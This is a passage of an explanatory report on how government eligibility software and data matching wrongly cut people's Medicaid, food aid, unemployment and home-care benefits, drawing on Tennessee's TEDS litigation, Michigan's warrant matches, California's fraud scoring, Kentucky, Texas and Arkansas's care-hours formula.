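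Sometimes staff could see a problem but could not correct it. One defect stopped appeals staff from updating the field that recorded whether a person had appealed in time to keep coverage. As a result, some people who had appealed in time lost that protection and got letters with wrong information.

A worker who suspects a fault in the software can report it. In Tennessee, a quality-control team then decides whether the worker or the software caused the error. If it was the software, the team passes the defect to Deloitte, the consulting firm that built the system, and the correction goes into an update. The team completed 3,538 of these reviews, covering both kinds of error, in just over 14 months. This process may eventually fix the rule, but applicants need medical care in the meantime.

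Hagan argued that automation had prevented far more mistakes than it caused. Under the old system, staff entered data, worked out eligibility and issued notices by hand. In its first year or so, the new system confirmed eligibility more than two million times without asking the member for a form. This was a considerable benefit, particularly for people who would have missed a deadline, but it went mostly to people with common circumstances whose data were in order.

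### Tennessee's TEDS

TennCare launched the Tennessee Eligibility Determination System (TEDS) statewide in May 2019. In 2020, 35 children and adults who had lost coverage sued in *A.M.C. v. Smith*. Judge Waverly Crenshaw held a five-day trial in November 2023 and ruled in August 2024 that TennCare had violated the Medicaid Act, the Constitution and the Americans with Disabilities Act.

Crenshaw found that TEDS had not reliably checked whether people belonged to the three groups of former SSI recipients, and had failed to identify some people who were still receiving SSI. Hagan's declaration lists these and other defects, with the dates TennCare had corrected them or planned to.

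| Defect | People affected | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Staff could not record that an appeal was in time to keep coverage | People appealing a termination | August 2019 |
| Parents whose earnings rose got a year of extra coverage, but their children sometimes did not | Children | February 2020 |
| Federal data wrongly showed that SSI had stopped | People still receiving SSI | Rechecks began in April 2020 |
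| Software did not link some newborns to their mothers, so coverage started late | Newborns | Partly in April 2020, the rest due that July |
| The latest Social Security income did not load | Disabled widows and widowers | May 2020 |
| Markers for Disabled Adult Child and Widow/Widower did not load reliably | People in those two groups | Due in July 2020, but April 2023 according to the court |

The last of these problems took the longest to fix. Crenshaw found that TennCare did not load the markers properly until almost four years after the launch. Elsewhere in the opinion, he wrote that workers had to look them up by hand only until 2020, so the July update may have fixed part of the problem. Accounts also differ on when TennCare added a simple safeguard, a question asking members whether they used to receive SSI. Hagan stated in May 2020 that TennCare had added it to one of its forms,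 but Crenshaw found that the agency added such questions only in September 2023.

The pandemic rule against ending Medicaid coverage limited the damage for about three of those four years. The defects could have caused existing members to lose coverage mainly in the ten months after the launch and again from April 2023, but they could have caused new applicants to be refused throughout.

#### Who lost coverage

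Carlissa Caudill had advanced lung disease and received SSI, so she qualified automatically. The federal data showed otherwise, and the questionnaire TennCare sent her did not ask about SSI. In August 2019 the agency wrote that she was not in any group it covered. She appealed, and her two new applications failed for the same reason. In November, after lawyers from the Tennessee Justice Center wrote to the agency, its staff checked her SSI record and restored her coverage. She had gone two months without coverage and avoided care her doctor wanted her to have.

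The state blamed the Social Security Administration for cases like Caudill's, and Hagan maintained that TEDS had responded correctly to the data it received. Even if it had, TennCare could have asked Caudill or checked with the federal agency before acting, and it later adopted such a check.

Michael Hill's case is close to the hypothetical one. When TennCare copied his record into TEDS, the software placed him in the Pickle category instead of Disabled Adult Child, so it counted too much of his income and put him over the limit. His sister appealed in May 2019, and lawyers sent evidence of the right category in June. TennCare accepted it the following April. While the appeal was pending, the agency wrongly ended his coverage and had to restore it.

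The transfer of records also merged DiJuana Davis's family with another family that had the same case number. TennCare then sent her letters to the wrong address, received no reply, and ended coverage for her and her five children. Without coverage, she could not have an operation that the agency had already approved. By the time she got her coverage back, she was pregnant and could no longer have the operation, which would have prevented the serious complications she had. A termination like hers could appear in the statistics as an ordinary procedural denial.

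#### How many people the errors affected

The court did not establish how many people wrongly lost coverage. The plaintiffs alleged that flaws in the process had affected around 250,000 people, according to *Federal court*, a news story on the ruling from the National Center for Law and Economic Justice, which helped represent them. TennCare's figures for particular defects were much smaller. When it searched for others whom the transfer had mistakenly put in Pickle, as it had Hill, it restored coverage to nine more people. It also identified 6,628 people whose federal data showed that they no longer received SSI. By April 2020 it had removed 2,773 of them and was rechecking the whole group. Some of those people had presumably lost SSI and did not qualify in any other way.

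From March 2019 to October 2022, TennCare received 88,604 timely appeals over terminations and renewals, and it resolved 84% in the member's favour without a hearing. But appeals are a poor guide to the overall error rate, as with Michigan's fraud findings, and some of these members may have won by sending in a document they had missed earlier.

TennCare also pointed to a state audit that tested TEDS on 61 members and found no problems. An audit that small could easily miss these defects. Former SSI recipients in the three groups made up about 1.7% of Medicaid members, so a random sample of 61 would have roughly a one in three chance of including none of them. A larger federal audit, done every three years, covers only people the state found eligible, so it leaves out denials and terminations. TennCare planned a separate review of 848 cases, half of them inactive, which had a better chance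 of finding wrongful denials.

#### Whether TennCare had considered every category

TennCare's director, Stephen Smith, argued that TEDS always checked every basis for coverage before a termination, as federal law requires. He said the software was designed to check them all, and if it got one wrong, the cause was bad data, a worker's mistake or some other defect.

Crenshaw rejected this distinction, reasoning that the state in effect ignores a category if its software tests someone for it without the information that would show the person belongs. He also held TennCare responsible for mistakes by both its software and its workers. He found discrimination under the Americans with Disabilities Act because the neglected categories were for disabled people and the agency had been slow to act on faults it knew about.

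The ruling did not depend on whether a person took part in each decision. TEDS can decide cases without human intervention, and it often approved applications and renewals overnight. But in some of the wrongful terminations, a worker made the mistake. In 2023 a TennCare employee looked for Patrick Guyton's Disabled Adult Child marker in the usual place on the screen and did not find it. According to Hagan, the employee should also have looked elsewhere. TennCare sent Guyton a termination notice even though his mother had already written on a form that he was in a programme for people with developmental disabilities and had faxed documents to prove it.

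#### Notices and hearings

Guyton's notice gave $914 as the monthly income limit for "the kind of TennCare Medicaid you get" but did not name the category. It said he might get a hearing if his income was below that amount. His income was above $914 but within the limits for the categories in which he qualified, so checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the mistake. His mother appealed anyway, he kept his coverage during the appeal, and TennCare admitted its mistake about a month later.

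In every notice, TennCare assured the person that it had considered them for different kinds of coverage. Crenshaw held that this was misleading because the agency knew that TEDS could not reliably check eligibility for some kinds.

Until December 2022, the notices also cited a 95-page set of eligibility rules instead of the rule that applied, and more than 179,000 people received this citation. Hagan acknowledged at trial that federal law required a specific citation, and explained that other changes to the system had seemed more urgent. Crenshaw held that the practice violated the Medicaid Act and due process. He also held that the notices violated due process by not explaining that TennCare could excuse a late appeal for good cause, or that a person who sent missing papers within 90 days could have coverage restored from the date it ended.

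A TennCare lawyer screened each unresolved appeal for a "valid factual dispute", meaning that the person would be entitled to coverage if they were right about the disputed facts. If the lawyer found none, the agency asked for more information and could close the appeal without a hearing.

This test was hard to pass when the mistake was in the software. The defect that gave extra coverage to parents but not always to their children led TennCare to end coverage for one of Samantha Turner's children in 2019 and refuse a new application for another. She told the call centre that if she, her husband and one child qualified, the other two children should as well. She was right, but she could not have known which rule had failed. TennCare asked her what mistake it had made, and closed both appeals when it received no answer in time.

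Smith defended the screening as a way to remove appeals that only objected to the law. An earlier appeals court ruling had allowed Tennessee to refuse hearings for such appeals when it abolished a whole category of coverage. Crenshaw held that the policy went much further in practice, because it turned away people like Turner who were disputing how the agency had applied the law to them. He ruled that it violated due process and the Medicaid Act.

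He ruled for the state on other points. The plaintiffs did not establish that a notice must explain why someone fails each of the 40-odd categories, or that TennCare's in-person help for disabled people was inadequate. TennCare had missed its 90-day target for thousands of hearings, but the plaintiffs lost on that issue because a temporary federal waiver was in effect.

#### The remedy

The plaintiffs had asked Crenshaw to restore coverage to everyone in the class who was still without it, until TennCare could check them properly. His August 2024 opinion found the state liable but did not order coverage restored. He sent the two sides to mediation over the remedy, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Federal judge in Tennessee sides with individuals terminated from Medicaid* (2024). In a September order, Crenshaw (2024) clarified that his ruling was not final and that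 the time to appeal would not start until he entered a final judgment.

### Michigan's Bridges and Marie Noon

Michigan uses a system called Bridges for Medicaid, food aid and other benefits. It is separate from MiDAS, the state's software for unemployment claims. The KFF Health News investigation *'I just wanted to give up'* found that Bridges had wrongly denied Medicaid to some disabled people and placed others in categories with narrower benefits.

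Marie Noon, a former bank manager, has a rare form of inflammatory arthritis and takes eight medications a day. She was unable to work for eight years before returning to a job. After losing her private insurance, she applied for Medicaid in August 2025. She qualified for Freedom to Work, a Michigan programme for disabled people with jobs. In September the state denied her application. The notice stated that she was not disabled and gave incorrect income information.

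For some disabled people, Medicaid counts only half of what they earn. If software does not register the disability, it can leave out the category the person belongs in and count too much income when it tests the others. Someone who earns $2,400 a month would have a countable income of $1,200 with the disability on record and $2,400 without it. To the caseworker, the error would look like an ordinary case of excess income.

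Noon called the state for help, but she said the workers knew nothing about Freedom to Work. She paid hundreds of dollars for prescriptions and agreed with her doctor to come in less often. Anastassia Kolosova, a lawyer at Disability Rights Michigan, helped her overturn the denial. Kolosova believes Bridges failed to identify Noon as disabled even though the state already had the information.

Lynn Sutfin, a spokesperson for Michigan's health department, said the department was not aware of any widespread or systemic problem with the way Bridges handles disability. Karen Walsh of Deloitte, which has run Bridges under contracts worth about $768 million since 2006, said the company had found "no system anomalies causing routine denials of Medicaid for people with disabilities". She added that people can lose a benefit, or fail to get one they think they deserve, for many reasons.

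Both replies are compatible with an error in Noon's case, but neither explains it. Evidence from patients, lawyers, notices and official emails shows that the problem affected other people too, but not how common it is. Kolosova had been unable to get a meeting with state officials about the cause. The state could settle much of the dispute by checking a sample of applicants it had refused as "not disabled" against the disability records it already holds.

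Misclassification will matter more from January 2027, when Medicaid's work requirements begin, because many disabled people will be exempt only if the software identifies them.

### Deloitte's role, and the evidence from Texas and Colorado

KFF Health News reported that at least 25 states have hired Deloitte to build or run systems that control access to benefits such as Medicaid. The company's contract in Tennessee is worth $1.12 billion over ten years. When it bid for work in Michigan, it cited experience with similar systems in 31 other states.

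States also reuse each other's designs. TEDS was based on one already used in Georgia, and Hagan estimated that abandoning a basic feature of that design would have added more than $500 million to Tennessee's costs. A shared design could spread a fault from one state to another, but there is no good evidence that this happened with the disability categories. Each state also has its own rules and old data.

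Using interviews and state records, KFF Health News found similar problems with disability coverage in Texas. In January 2024, the National Health Law Program and two other advocacy groups asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Deloitte over its work on the Texas eligibility system, alleging that errors had caused eligible people to lose coverage. Deloitte rejected the allegations. The complaint is weaker evidence than the Tennessee ruling, which followed a trial with witnesses from both sides.

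In Colorado, where Deloitte also runs the eligibility system, a state audit found errors in 67% of the notices it sampled. A notice can contain errors even when the decision it reports is correct, so 67% is not the error rate for the decisions themselves.

Deloitte responds to criticism by saying that the states own the systems and decide what they should do. Tennessee's case partly supports this, because Hagan had the final say on the design of TEDS, and the plaintiffs sued TennCare rather than Deloitte. Still, a state may find it hard to direct software that its staff do not fully understand. In 2010 Michigan's auditor reported that Deloitte had not passed on enough knowledge for the state to run Bridges independently. Sutfin says the state can now do so.

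### The automatic-renewal error of 2023

The coding error that affected the most states was in automatic renewal. Federal rules require states to check each person's eligibility separately. Many systems instead checked whole households, and if they could not renew one member, they sent a form that covered everyone.

Children usually qualify for Medicaid at higher incomes than their parents. For example, a mother, father and daughter might all be on Medicaid in a state where the income limit for a family of three is $34,000 a year for adults and $50,000 for children. The state's wage data might then show that the parents' earnings have risen to $40,000.

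| | Person by person, as the law requires | Household as a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Parents, over their limit | State sends a form | State sends a form |
| Daughter, under her limit | State renews her coverage | State waits for the same form |
| If nobody returns the form | Parents lose coverage, daughter keeps hers | All three lose coverage |

The parents might reasonably ignore the form because they know they now earn too much to qualify. Under the faulty rule, their daughter would lose coverage even though the state had already confirmed everything it needed to renew it. The agency would record a procedural denial, and a caseworker who opened the file would see only that the family had not replied. This probably helps explain why the error went unnoticed for so long.

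CMS warned all the states about the problem in August 2023. The following month it announced that 30 of them had reported having it, and that nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, would get their coverage back. States had to stop procedural terminations for the people affected until they had corrected their systems or found another way to protect them. These people were about 2% of the more than 25 million who lost Medicaid after the pandemic protection ended. Their terminations were clearly wrongful, whereas for most of the others nobody knows whether the person still qualified.

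### How Colorado's programmers changed the rules

In September 2004, Colorado replaced several older systems with the Colorado Benefits Management System, which covered Medicaid, food stamps and cash aid. The law professor Danielle Citron wrote in a 2008 article, *Technological Due Process*, that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system between its launch and April 2007.

Some of the coded rules contradicted the law. The system denied Medicaid to women with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised. It denied food stamps to people with past drug convictions, although Colorado law allowed them to receive the aid. Another rule made caseworkers ask applicants whether they were beggars, which no law required.

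When an agency wants to change a rule that binds the public, it normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and explain its decision, and people can then challenge the result in court. Citron argued that programmers can change the rule in practice without any of these steps. They have to turn legal language, with its exceptions and room for judgement, into exact instructions. If they leave out an exception, the state has in effect repealed it for everyone whose case goes through the system, and the agency may not know about the change.

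Agencies had informal ways of changing policy before they had software. A training manual or a supervisor's memo can also misstate the law, and the older Colorado systems surely contained mistakes too. However, software is harder for a lawyer to read than a manual, and it applies mistakes that a caseworker who knows the law could disregard in a manual.

Citron's argument is strongest where the law leaves a choice open. The cancer rule was an error that the state could correct by following the law. Other coding decisions fill gaps in the law, such as which of two conflicting income figures to use or how to divide a quarter's wages into weeks. These may have no single correct answer, so testing the software against the law will not show which choice is right. Citron proposed that agencies should not automate policies that had never been through rulemaking, and that they should publish and test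 their code. Publishing the code would have let outsiders look for the missing cancer exception before the system denied anyone benefits.

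## Denials based on matches with other databases

Software with correctly coded rules can still wrongly deny benefits if it uses a bad record from another organisation. A match may also point to the wrong person, or be accurate but not prove what the law requires.

### How matches go wrong

Data-matching software searches another database for details that identify a claimant, usually some combination of Social Security number, name and date of birth. A strict rule requires every character to agree, while a looser rule can match "Jon Smith" to "John Smith". Looser rules miss fewer people who are in both databases, but they match more claimants to other people's records.

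A missed match or a false match can hurt a claimant, depending on what the agency is looking for. California's Employment Development Department (EDD), which runs unemployment insurance, checks applicants against driver's licence records to confirm their identity, so a missed match counts against the worker. This can happen when someone applies with a middle initial but the licence has the full middle name, according to *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), a report by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's non-partisan adviser. When an agency checks a list of warrants or deaths, a false match hurts the claimant.

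Timing causes errors even when the software finds the right person. A wage database may still list an old job, and a warrant may stay on file long after a court has dismissed the case. The records being compared may also cover different periods, as when Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, compared weekly claims with quarterly wages.

An agency can treat a match as a lead, with the benefit continuing until someone has looked into the case and established the facts, or as a finding that changes the case by itself and that the claimant has to disprove. Georgia uses mismatches as leads when it renews food aid. A bot (a program that carries out routine steps in another system) compares the renewal form with the case record and flags differences for a merit worker, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025).

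A mismatch that only prompts a request for documents can still lead to a denial if the worker doesn't respond. California's Employment Development Department (EDD) sent about 40% of unemployment applications to staff, partly because of its strict identity checks, and asked workers whose details did not match for more documents. During the pandemic, it disqualified 3.4 million claims, about one in four, because workers did not respond to requests for information, nearly always about identity. At the time, each field office had an estimated 450 pounds of unopened mail, and fewer than 1% of callers reached staff. The Legislative Analyst's Office found that about 200,000 workers appealed and that the appeals board overturned EDD's decision in 78% of those cases.

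### What 99% accuracy means for a million people

Suppose a state runs a database match on everyone who receives a benefit, and a million of them are eligible. If the match clears 99% of the eligible recipients and flags 99% of the ineligible ones, it will wrongly flag 10,000 eligible people. Whether they outnumber the people it correctly flags depends on how many recipients are ineligible.

| Ineligible people receiving the benefit | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
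|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 990 | 10,000 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 10,000 | 9% |

If the agency cuts off everyone who is flagged, 10,000 eligible people lose their benefits in all three cases. If it writes to them first and cuts off only those who do not reply, the number depends on how many eligible people miss the letter. If 30% miss it, 3,000 still lose their benefits.

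Real base rates can be lower than any in the table. In 2020 a team appointed by California's governor found that EDD staff uncovered one fraudulent claim for every 500 they flagged for closer review, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2022-23 Budget* (2022). Staff flagged those claims themselves, so the problem is not limited to software. The reviews may have missed some fraud, but an agency that denied every flagged claim would still mostly be denying honest people.

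### Michigan's food-aid bans for outstanding warrants

In January 2013 Michigan began checking people on public assistance against a state police list of outstanding felony warrants. The state used Bridges, the eligibility system that later denied Marie Noon Medicaid. According to *Barry v. Corrigan*, a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, when Bridges found a match, it set the case to close, scheduled the end of benefits and generated a notice. The state police reported 4,562 matches in the first two months.

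Michigan law barred anyone with an outstanding felony warrant from receiving aid. Federal law is narrower. To disqualify someone from SNAP over a felony charge, the state had to find that the person was fleeing to avoid prosecution or custody and that the authorities were actively seeking them. People cannot flee a warrant they don't know about, so a match could not establish this even when it identified the right person. Since November 2015 a federal rule has spelled out one test that states may use:

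- There is a felony warrant for the person.
- The person knows about the warrant or should reasonably have expected it.
- The person has done something to avoid arrest or jail.
- The police are actively seeking the person, meaning that they intend to enforce the warrant within 20 to 30 days.

Michigan's match checked only the first of these. Kenneth Anderson, one of the plaintiffs, needed oxygen 24 hours a day and could not walk unassisted. Police had questioned him in 2009 about drugs in his home that belonged to his nephew, but they did not arrest him or tell him about a warrant. The state refused him food aid because of a warrant for heroin possession.

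#### Walter Barry's warrant

*Barry v. Lyon* (Daughtrey, 2016), the Sixth Circuit's ruling, describes the case of Walter Barry, a mentally disabled man who lived with his mother in Detroit and received $186 a month. In December 2012 the state told him that his food aid would end because of a "criminal justice disqualification". His mother took him to the police, who fingerprinted him and confirmed in writing that he had no criminal history with them. At a hearing in January, a judge found that the agency could not establish a basis for the disqualification and ordered it to restore his benefits.

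In May an employee of the agency's inspector general checked the police database and reported a warrant dated 1989. Barry's caseworker wrote that "the worker had to follow procedure and close the case again." So two people had looked at the case, but one had only confirmed the match in the database that produced it, and the other thought the rules required closing the case.

Walter Barry sued in July 2013. The warrant turned out to come from an arrest of his brother, who had given Walter's name as his own. In October an official email said that the case had ended in 1989 and that the warrant would be removed from the database. Almost a year later, after the inspector general's office had again told Barry's mother that he was disqualified, police found his name still in the database.

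Donitha Copeland, another plaintiff, lost her food aid over a warrant for bad cheques in Kalamazoo, a city she had never visited. She had already reported that someone had stolen her identity. She had to travel to Kalamazoo, turn herself in and spend eight hours in jail to clear her name. The court dropped the charges after photographs showed that someone else had written the cheques.

#### The notice and the ruling

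The notice said that "you or a member of your group" was ineligible, but it did not name the person, the charge or the police force that wanted them, or specify which of the agency's five types of criminal-justice disqualification applied. The notice told people to contact local police, and the agency had instructed its staff not to tell callers that they were listed as fugitives.

Michigan argued that the harm came from mistakes in the police database, which the claimants should have challenged. It pointed out that hearings had reversed only 13 of these disqualifications between February 2013 and August 2014. This is weak evidence that the rest were right, because the notice gave people little reason to think they could win, and a hearing that asked only whether a warrant existed would have upheld the decision against someone like Anderson.

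In January 2015 Judge Judith Levy ruled against Michigan, and the Sixth Circuit upheld her decision in August 2016. The appeals court held that the state had added a condition for food aid that federal law did not allow, and that its notices violated due process. Levy's order stopped the state from automatically disqualifying people because of a felony warrant alone.

In January 2017 the state sent notices to about 18,200 people it had refused aid or cut off between 30 December 2012 and 9 January 2015, according to the ACLU of Michigan, which represented the plaintiffs. Most were due a lump sum of $3,120 in food aid ($130 a month for two years). About 500 had also lost or been refused aid for another reason. The ACLU of Michigan's *Food Assistance Cut Off Without Due Process* estimates the total owed at $60 million. Some of the 18,200 may have been fleeing, but the state had not tried to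 find out which.

### California's suspended unemployment claims

During the pandemic, Congress created unemployment benefits for self-employed people, who had no employer to confirm their claims. Applicants could backdate a claim and receive several thousand dollars at once. Organised criminals used this and other weaknesses to steal an estimated $100 billion to $135 billion in unemployment benefits nationally, according to *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026), an article on fraud detection in welfare programmes.

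In December 2020, California's Employment Development Department (EDD) hired Pondera, a company owned by Thomson Reuters, to review nearly 10 million existing claims. Pondera's software gave the claims fraud risk scores based on EDD's own data and outside sources, according to EDD's *Fraud Tools Assessment*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, says in its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) to the Federal Trade Commission that the vendor's data comes from sources such as social media, credit reports and housing records.

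EDD stopped paying the claims flagged by the review and did not begin notifying claimants until 6 January 2021, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Legislative Oversight of Ongoing Challenges at EDD* (2021). Most claimants had to prove their identity through ID.me, an online service, to restart payments. Staff are very unlikely to have examined each claim before payments stopped. Early in the pandemic they could process about 2,000 claims a day by hand, and at that pace the 1.1 million flagged claims would have taken 18 months.

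Published counts of the affected claims differ because they cover different groups and dates. CBS News' *1.4 Million Virus Unemployment Claims Suspended In California* and Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud* both reported early figures from California's Employment Development Department.

| Claims or people | What the figure counts | Source |
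|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | Claims EDD considered potentially fraudulent | CBS News |
| Nearly 2 million | Those it had already disqualified | CBS News |
| 1.4 million | Claims it suspended | CBS News |
| 1.1 million | People among the 1.4 million whom it told to verify their identity | Pacific Coast Business Times |
| 409,000 | Those who had done so by 18 February 2021 | Pacific Coast Business Times |
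| At least 600,000 | Claims later confirmed as legitimate, out of 1.1 million suspended on fraud scores | Legislative Analyst's Office |

By the last of these figures, at least 55% of the suspended claims were legitimate. EPIC counts everyone who never verified as a fraudster and so gives the software an accuracy rate of 46%. That is the share of flags that could have been right, not the accuracy across all 10 million claims. By February 2021, about 454,000 people had not opened the email. Some of those who did not respond were no doubt criminals using stolen names, but the Legislative Analyst's Office points out that honest people also had reasons not to respond to EDD's identity requests. Many had already used up their benefits, and others had given up after failing to get documents through.

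EDD credits the software with preventing about 950,000 fraudulent claims worth $10.5 billion in 2020 and 2021. However, EDD's fraud estimate for the regular state programme included workers who had simply not confirmed their identity. If it counted these claims the same way, the 950,000 would include some honest ones.

The people who did prove their identity went several weeks without pay. EDD could have avoided much of this by warning people and giving them three weeks to verify before it stopped payments, as the Legislative Analyst's Office suggested at the time, but criminals would then have collected benefits for another three weeks. In January 2022 EDD and Thomson Reuters recalibrated the software to affect fewer legitimate claimants. The next month the Legislative Analyst's Office advised the legislature to reject the contracts, but EDD was still reporting results from the software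 for 2022. Some agencies now use AI risk scores to flag cases for caseworkers, and it matters just as much whether they treat those scores as leads to investigate or as findings.

### Kentucky's spending patterns

Kentucky has disqualified people from SNAP, the federal food aid program, because their purchases fitted a pattern that investigators treat as a sign of trafficking, which means selling benefits for cash. Investigators search benefit card records for signs such as several purchases in a day, whole-dollar totals, wrong PINs and attempts to spend more than the balance, none of which breaks SNAP rules.

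*Single mother sues — and beats — Kentucky for kicking her off food stamps* (Goodman, 2025) investigates the case of a woman who worked at the store where she shopped. She sometimes bought lunch there and groceries after her shift, and her child occasionally used her food stamp card. A hearing officer disqualified her anyway, relying only on the pattern of purchases. She sued, and a judge ruled for her in 2023.

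In more than two dozen cases since 2020, hearing officers, who are supposed to guard against weak accusations, found that people had trafficked their benefits even though the state's only evidence was spending patterns. One woman lost food aid for a year because of eight back-to-back purchases over the course of a year, a few wrong PINs, some balance checks and a few attempts to spend more than her balance. She explained that everyone forgets something and has to go back into the store. A second hearing had the same result.

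Others never had a hearing. The state's letters ask people to waive their hearing and accept the penalty, usually a one-year ban for a first offence. By 2023 almost a quarter of disqualifications came through these waivers. Total disqualifications rose from fewer than 100 in 2015 to more than 1,800 in 2023, though the number that relied on spending patterns alone is unknown.

Kendra Steele, a spokesperson for the state agency, told Goodman that the agency had "never" brought a trafficking case based solely on transaction data, and agreed that such data would not prove intent. The hearing decisions contradict her first claim. David Super, a law professor at Georgetown who has studied these cases for decades, says that transaction data was originally meant to identify possible fraud, not to prove it. Investigators could use a suspicious pattern to decide which store's video to request or which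 witness to interview. In 2023 a second Kentucky judge ordered the agency to stop disqualifying people on transaction data alone, but at least three later lawsuits allege that it has continued.

### Texas's death-match bot

Texas uses a bot to find SNAP recipients who have died. The bot collects death records from the state's Bureau of Vital Statistics and the Social Security Administration and looks for perfect matches with records in the eligibility system. If it finds a match and the person lived alone, it updates the case to send a notice of adverse action, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service. Illinois lets a bot process a household's periodic report only if nothing has changed, and sends reports with any change to a merit worker.

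The Texas design is easier to justify than a warrant match. A one-person household is no longer eligible for food aid once that person dies, but someone with a warrant may not be fleeing. Nearly everyone listed as dead in official records is dead, so the share of false flags is probably small. Requiring a perfect match also makes the bot less likely to confuse two people with similar names.

Agreement between state records and Social Security's files does not protect a living person whom someone has recorded as dead by mistake. States supply many of the death reports in Social Security's files, so both sources can contain the same error. The person then has to notice the letter and respond before the benefit stops. A phone call or visit from a caseworker would catch some of these mistakes, but it would require many calls about people who have died.

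### The Computer Matching Act and its limits

Congress set rules for some of these comparisons in the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which amended the Privacy Act. If an agency uses a match that the act covers, it may not deny, reduce, suspend or end a federal benefit because of the result until it has:

- independently verified the information
- sent the person a notice of its findings and explained how to contest them
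- waited until the programme's deadline for responding has passed, or 30 days if the programme has no deadline

For income and savings, the agency must confirm the amount, whether the person actually had access to the money, and when. Confirming the dates would expose an out-of-date wage record. Under a narrow exception, the agency can skip verification for certain data about other federal benefits if a board within the federal agency is highly confident that the data is accurate. The person must still get notice and time to respond.

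The act applies to a state agency when it matches records from a federal agency's files to check eligibility for a federal benefit. It does not cover a comparison between two state databases, even if the federal government pays for the whole benefit. It also does not cover a state's comparison with purely commercial data. The table shows how these rules would apply to the cases, though no court has ruled on most of these points.

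| Case | Records the state compared with its own | Does the act apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's wrong SSI data | Federal benefit records | Probably |
| Texas's death matches | Federal and state death records | Probably, for the federal records |
| Michigan's warrant matches | State police records | No |
| MiDAS | Wage reports from employers to the state | No |
| California's fraud scores | State and outside data | Only if federal files formed part of the match |
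| Kentucky's spending patterns | Purchases on benefit cards | Probably not |

Enforcement depends largely on the federal agency that supplies the data, which must stop sharing records if it has reason to believe a state is breaking the rules. Where the act does not apply, claimants must rely on the programme's own rules and the Constitution, as the *Barry* plaintiffs did. Gilman argues that individual hearings are too limited to correct faults that affect thousands of people. Barry's first hearing supports this. The judge restored his benefits but could not remove the warrant from the police database, and less than four months later the state used the warrant to close his case again.

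## Formulas that set hours of home care

In the cases so far, software produced a result that a caseworker might or might not check. In many home-care programmes, a nurse or other assessor first visits the claimant, asks questions and enters the answers. A formula then sets the amount of care, which the assessor cannot change despite having seen how the claimant lives.

Medicaid pays for home care mainly through waivers, which are optional programmes for people whose needs would qualify them for a nursing home or similar institution. Every state uses automated tools to help decide who is eligible, according to Osman, Paul and Weil's *Calculated Need* (2025), a report for the non-profit Upturn. Some states also use a formula to set each person's hours or budget.

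A cut in hours is an adverse action, but it is harder to prove wrongful than a denial of food aid, because no law specifies how many hours of help someone who cannot get out of bed alone should get. Most court cases have therefore concerned how the state built or adopted its formula and how well it explained the results.

### How Arkansas's formula replaced the nurse's judgement

ARChoices, an Arkansas programme for older people and adults with physical disabilities, pays aides to help with tasks such as bathing and cooking. Until 2013 a nurse from the state's Department of Human Services (DHS) visited each person, asked about 30 questions and decided on the weekly hours, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a briefing from the law firm that sued the state. That year DHS introduced an assessment with more than 280 questions, but the nurse still set the hours. In January 2016 it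 handed that decision to a formula called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), which worked in three steps:

1. The nurse scored the answers. For tasks such as eating or using the toilet, the scale ran from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent). The nurse also recorded diagnoses and treatments.
2. The software took about 60 of the items and followed a series of branches, like a flowchart, to put the person in one of 23 groups.
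3. The person received the weekly hours that DHS had attached to that group.

interRAI, a coalition of health researchers, developed the grouping based on studies of how much more care some groups need than others. The state itself chose the hours for each group, and DHS admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it used to choose them.

The top group received 81 hours a week, but by November 2016 only one person had qualified. Another 158 people received 46 hours, and everyone else the state had assessed received 37 or fewer, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018). Under the old rules, a nurse could give a younger disabled adult up to 56 hours a week. Anyone who had been getting 56 hours and was not among those 159 people lost at least 19 hours a week, about a third of their care.

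*What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018), an article in The Verge, describes the case of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, uses a wheelchair and has stiffened hands. In 2016, an assessor typed in her answers and told her that her hours of home care would fall from 56 to 32, although her condition had not improved. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, said that nurses told his clients, "It's not me; it's the computer."

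In May 2016 DHS found that the formula had cut hours for 47% of the people it had reassessed and raised them for 43%. Legal Aid of Arkansas said about 4,000 people had lost hours, but DHS did not release figures on how large the cuts or increases were. Around 100 people went to Legal Aid, most of whom had been receiving at least 40 hours and lost 20% to 60% of them. People with large cuts are more likely to look for a lawyer, so these cases are probably worse than average. However, the low cap on hours for most groups supports the firm's view that the most severely disabled people lost the most.

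#### Scores that moved people into the wrong group

On a handful of items, a score of 3 instead of 4 could reduce someone's care by dozens of hours a month. On the scale for daily tasks, 3 means "limited" assistance and 4 means "extensive" assistance, and two careful nurses might disagree about which applies. So the nurse's judgement still mattered a great deal, but the nurses did not know how the formula used it. Senior DHS officials testified that they could not explain the formula either, and knew of nobody in the department who could.

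De Liban kept a list of what he called "algorithmic absurdities". One assessor recorded that a client had no foot problems because the client was an amputee. De Liban also said that someone who caught pneumonia could get fewer hours because the diagnosis put them in a different group. Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who leads interRAI, denied this, saying the formula accounted for it.

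Two faults in the software are better established. The first was that the software vendor had used a version of the formula that left out diabetes. This emerged in October 2016, during a federal trial over the hours of Ethel Jacobs, who was 90. De Liban asked Fries, who was testifying, to work out her group from her assessment. Fries's answer differed from the state's, and after a break a lawyer for the state admitted the mistake and said DHS would restore her hours.

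Fries later reported that the omission had hurt about 19% of the programme's roughly 8,000 beneficiaries, or about 1,500 people. He did not consider it an error, since New York used the same version, but he found that the other version matched Arkansas slightly better.

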